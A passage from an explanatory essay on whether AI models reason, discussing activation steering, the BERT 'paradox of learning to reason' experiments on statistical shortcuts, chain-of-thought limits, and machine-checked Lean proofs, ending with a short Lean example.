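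It also isn't clear that the direction represents deduction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the deductive direction raised Llama's score from 76.3% to 78.3%, and the abductive direction raised it to 78.2%. Both directions may capture something more general, such as care or persistence. The paper doesn't break the JustLogic scores down by label, so it doesn't rule out that the deductive direction works partly by changing how often the model answers Unknown.

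Zhao and colleagues used the same technique on individual reasoning steps. They computed a direction from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this direction could make a model use a self-check it would otherwise have ignored and correct an earlier error. Whether a model uses a line it has written seems to depend partly on its internal state, which a reader can't see from the text.

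### What a network can compute and what it learns

A network may also be able to represent a correct inference procedure but learn something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* using BERT, an early transformer much smaller than today's models. Each of their questions consists of facts, if-then rules and a query, and the answer is True if the query is provable and False otherwise.

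"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first sets BERT's parameters by hand, so that the first layer reads the text and each layer after it carries out one round of forward chaining. The paper proves that n layers are enough for proofs of up to n − 2 steps. Its 12-layer version correctly answered every question that needed up to ten steps.

Then they trained BERT in the usual way, on questions from two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The other assigns the answers first and picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce every possible question of this type, but with different frequencies. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

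| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem, because accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed one of the generators.

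Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning statistical features of the questions, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be True when there are many rules, and a network can beat chance by counting them. Better construction would remove the shortcuts in JustLogic, but this one follows from logic itself. The researchers balanced the number of rules in one version of their data, but they argue that there are countless other features and that removing them all at once isn't feasible.

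"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" concludes that BERT had not learned to reason. That may be slightly too harsh, since the model trained on rules-first questions got nearly all the two-step questions from the other generator right. It could have learned to make short inferences and relied on statistical patterns for longer ones. BERT also wrote no intermediate steps, so the experiment doesn't show what a modern reasoning model has learned. It does show that a model can learn the wrong procedure and still be almost perfectly accurate on questions like those it was trained on.

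The hand-built network also helps explain what a chain of thought adds. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a word. If it writes down the facts it has derived, it can read them back and continue from there, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the proof.

The theorem shows that Zhang and colleagues' design achieves n − 2, but it doesn't set an upper limit. A better-designed network could join "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", and double the distance covered with each round. But complexity theorists generally expect that no such method works for every set of rules with several conditions each, so some long proofs should be impossible for a network without written steps. Strings of dots can't replace the steps in those proofs, because dots let the network do more work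 in parallel but can't carry an intermediate result into the next round.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

The strongest evidence that models can produce long valid derivations comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026. Bubeck told the magazine that the model did this by reasoning in text, without the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI released only a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

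Other systems do use Lean. One that Quanta Magazine mentions, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, relies on it to guide and check the model's output.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a proof that passes is valid even if some of the model's notes played no part in producing it, or if the model found the key idea by something closer to retrieval than to inference. A surface cue that predicts True or False doesn't help the model pass, because Lean requires a proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, just as they have to check the formulas they give to a solver.

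A model's success in mathematics doesn't make its one-word answers reliable. A model can fail many times before it finds a proof, and Lean rejects the failed attempts, but nothing checks a bare "False" about Ben. Random guessing also picks the right label out of three a third of the time, while it rarely produces a valid proof.

For a question as small as Ben's, the machine-checked version takes three lines, after a few more that declare the names:

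```
example (h2 : loud Ben) (h3 : ∀ x, kind x → patient x)
    (h4 : ∀ x, patient x → ¬ loud x) : ¬ kind Ben :=
  fun h => h4 Ben (h3 Ben h) h2
```

The first two lines of code state premises 2, 3 and 4 and the conclusion, and the third is the proof. It assumes that Ben is kind (h), then uses h3 to infer that he is patient and h4 to infer that he is not loud, which contradicts h2. If the proof used the premise about teachers instead of h3, Lean would reject it, even though the conclusion would still be true.
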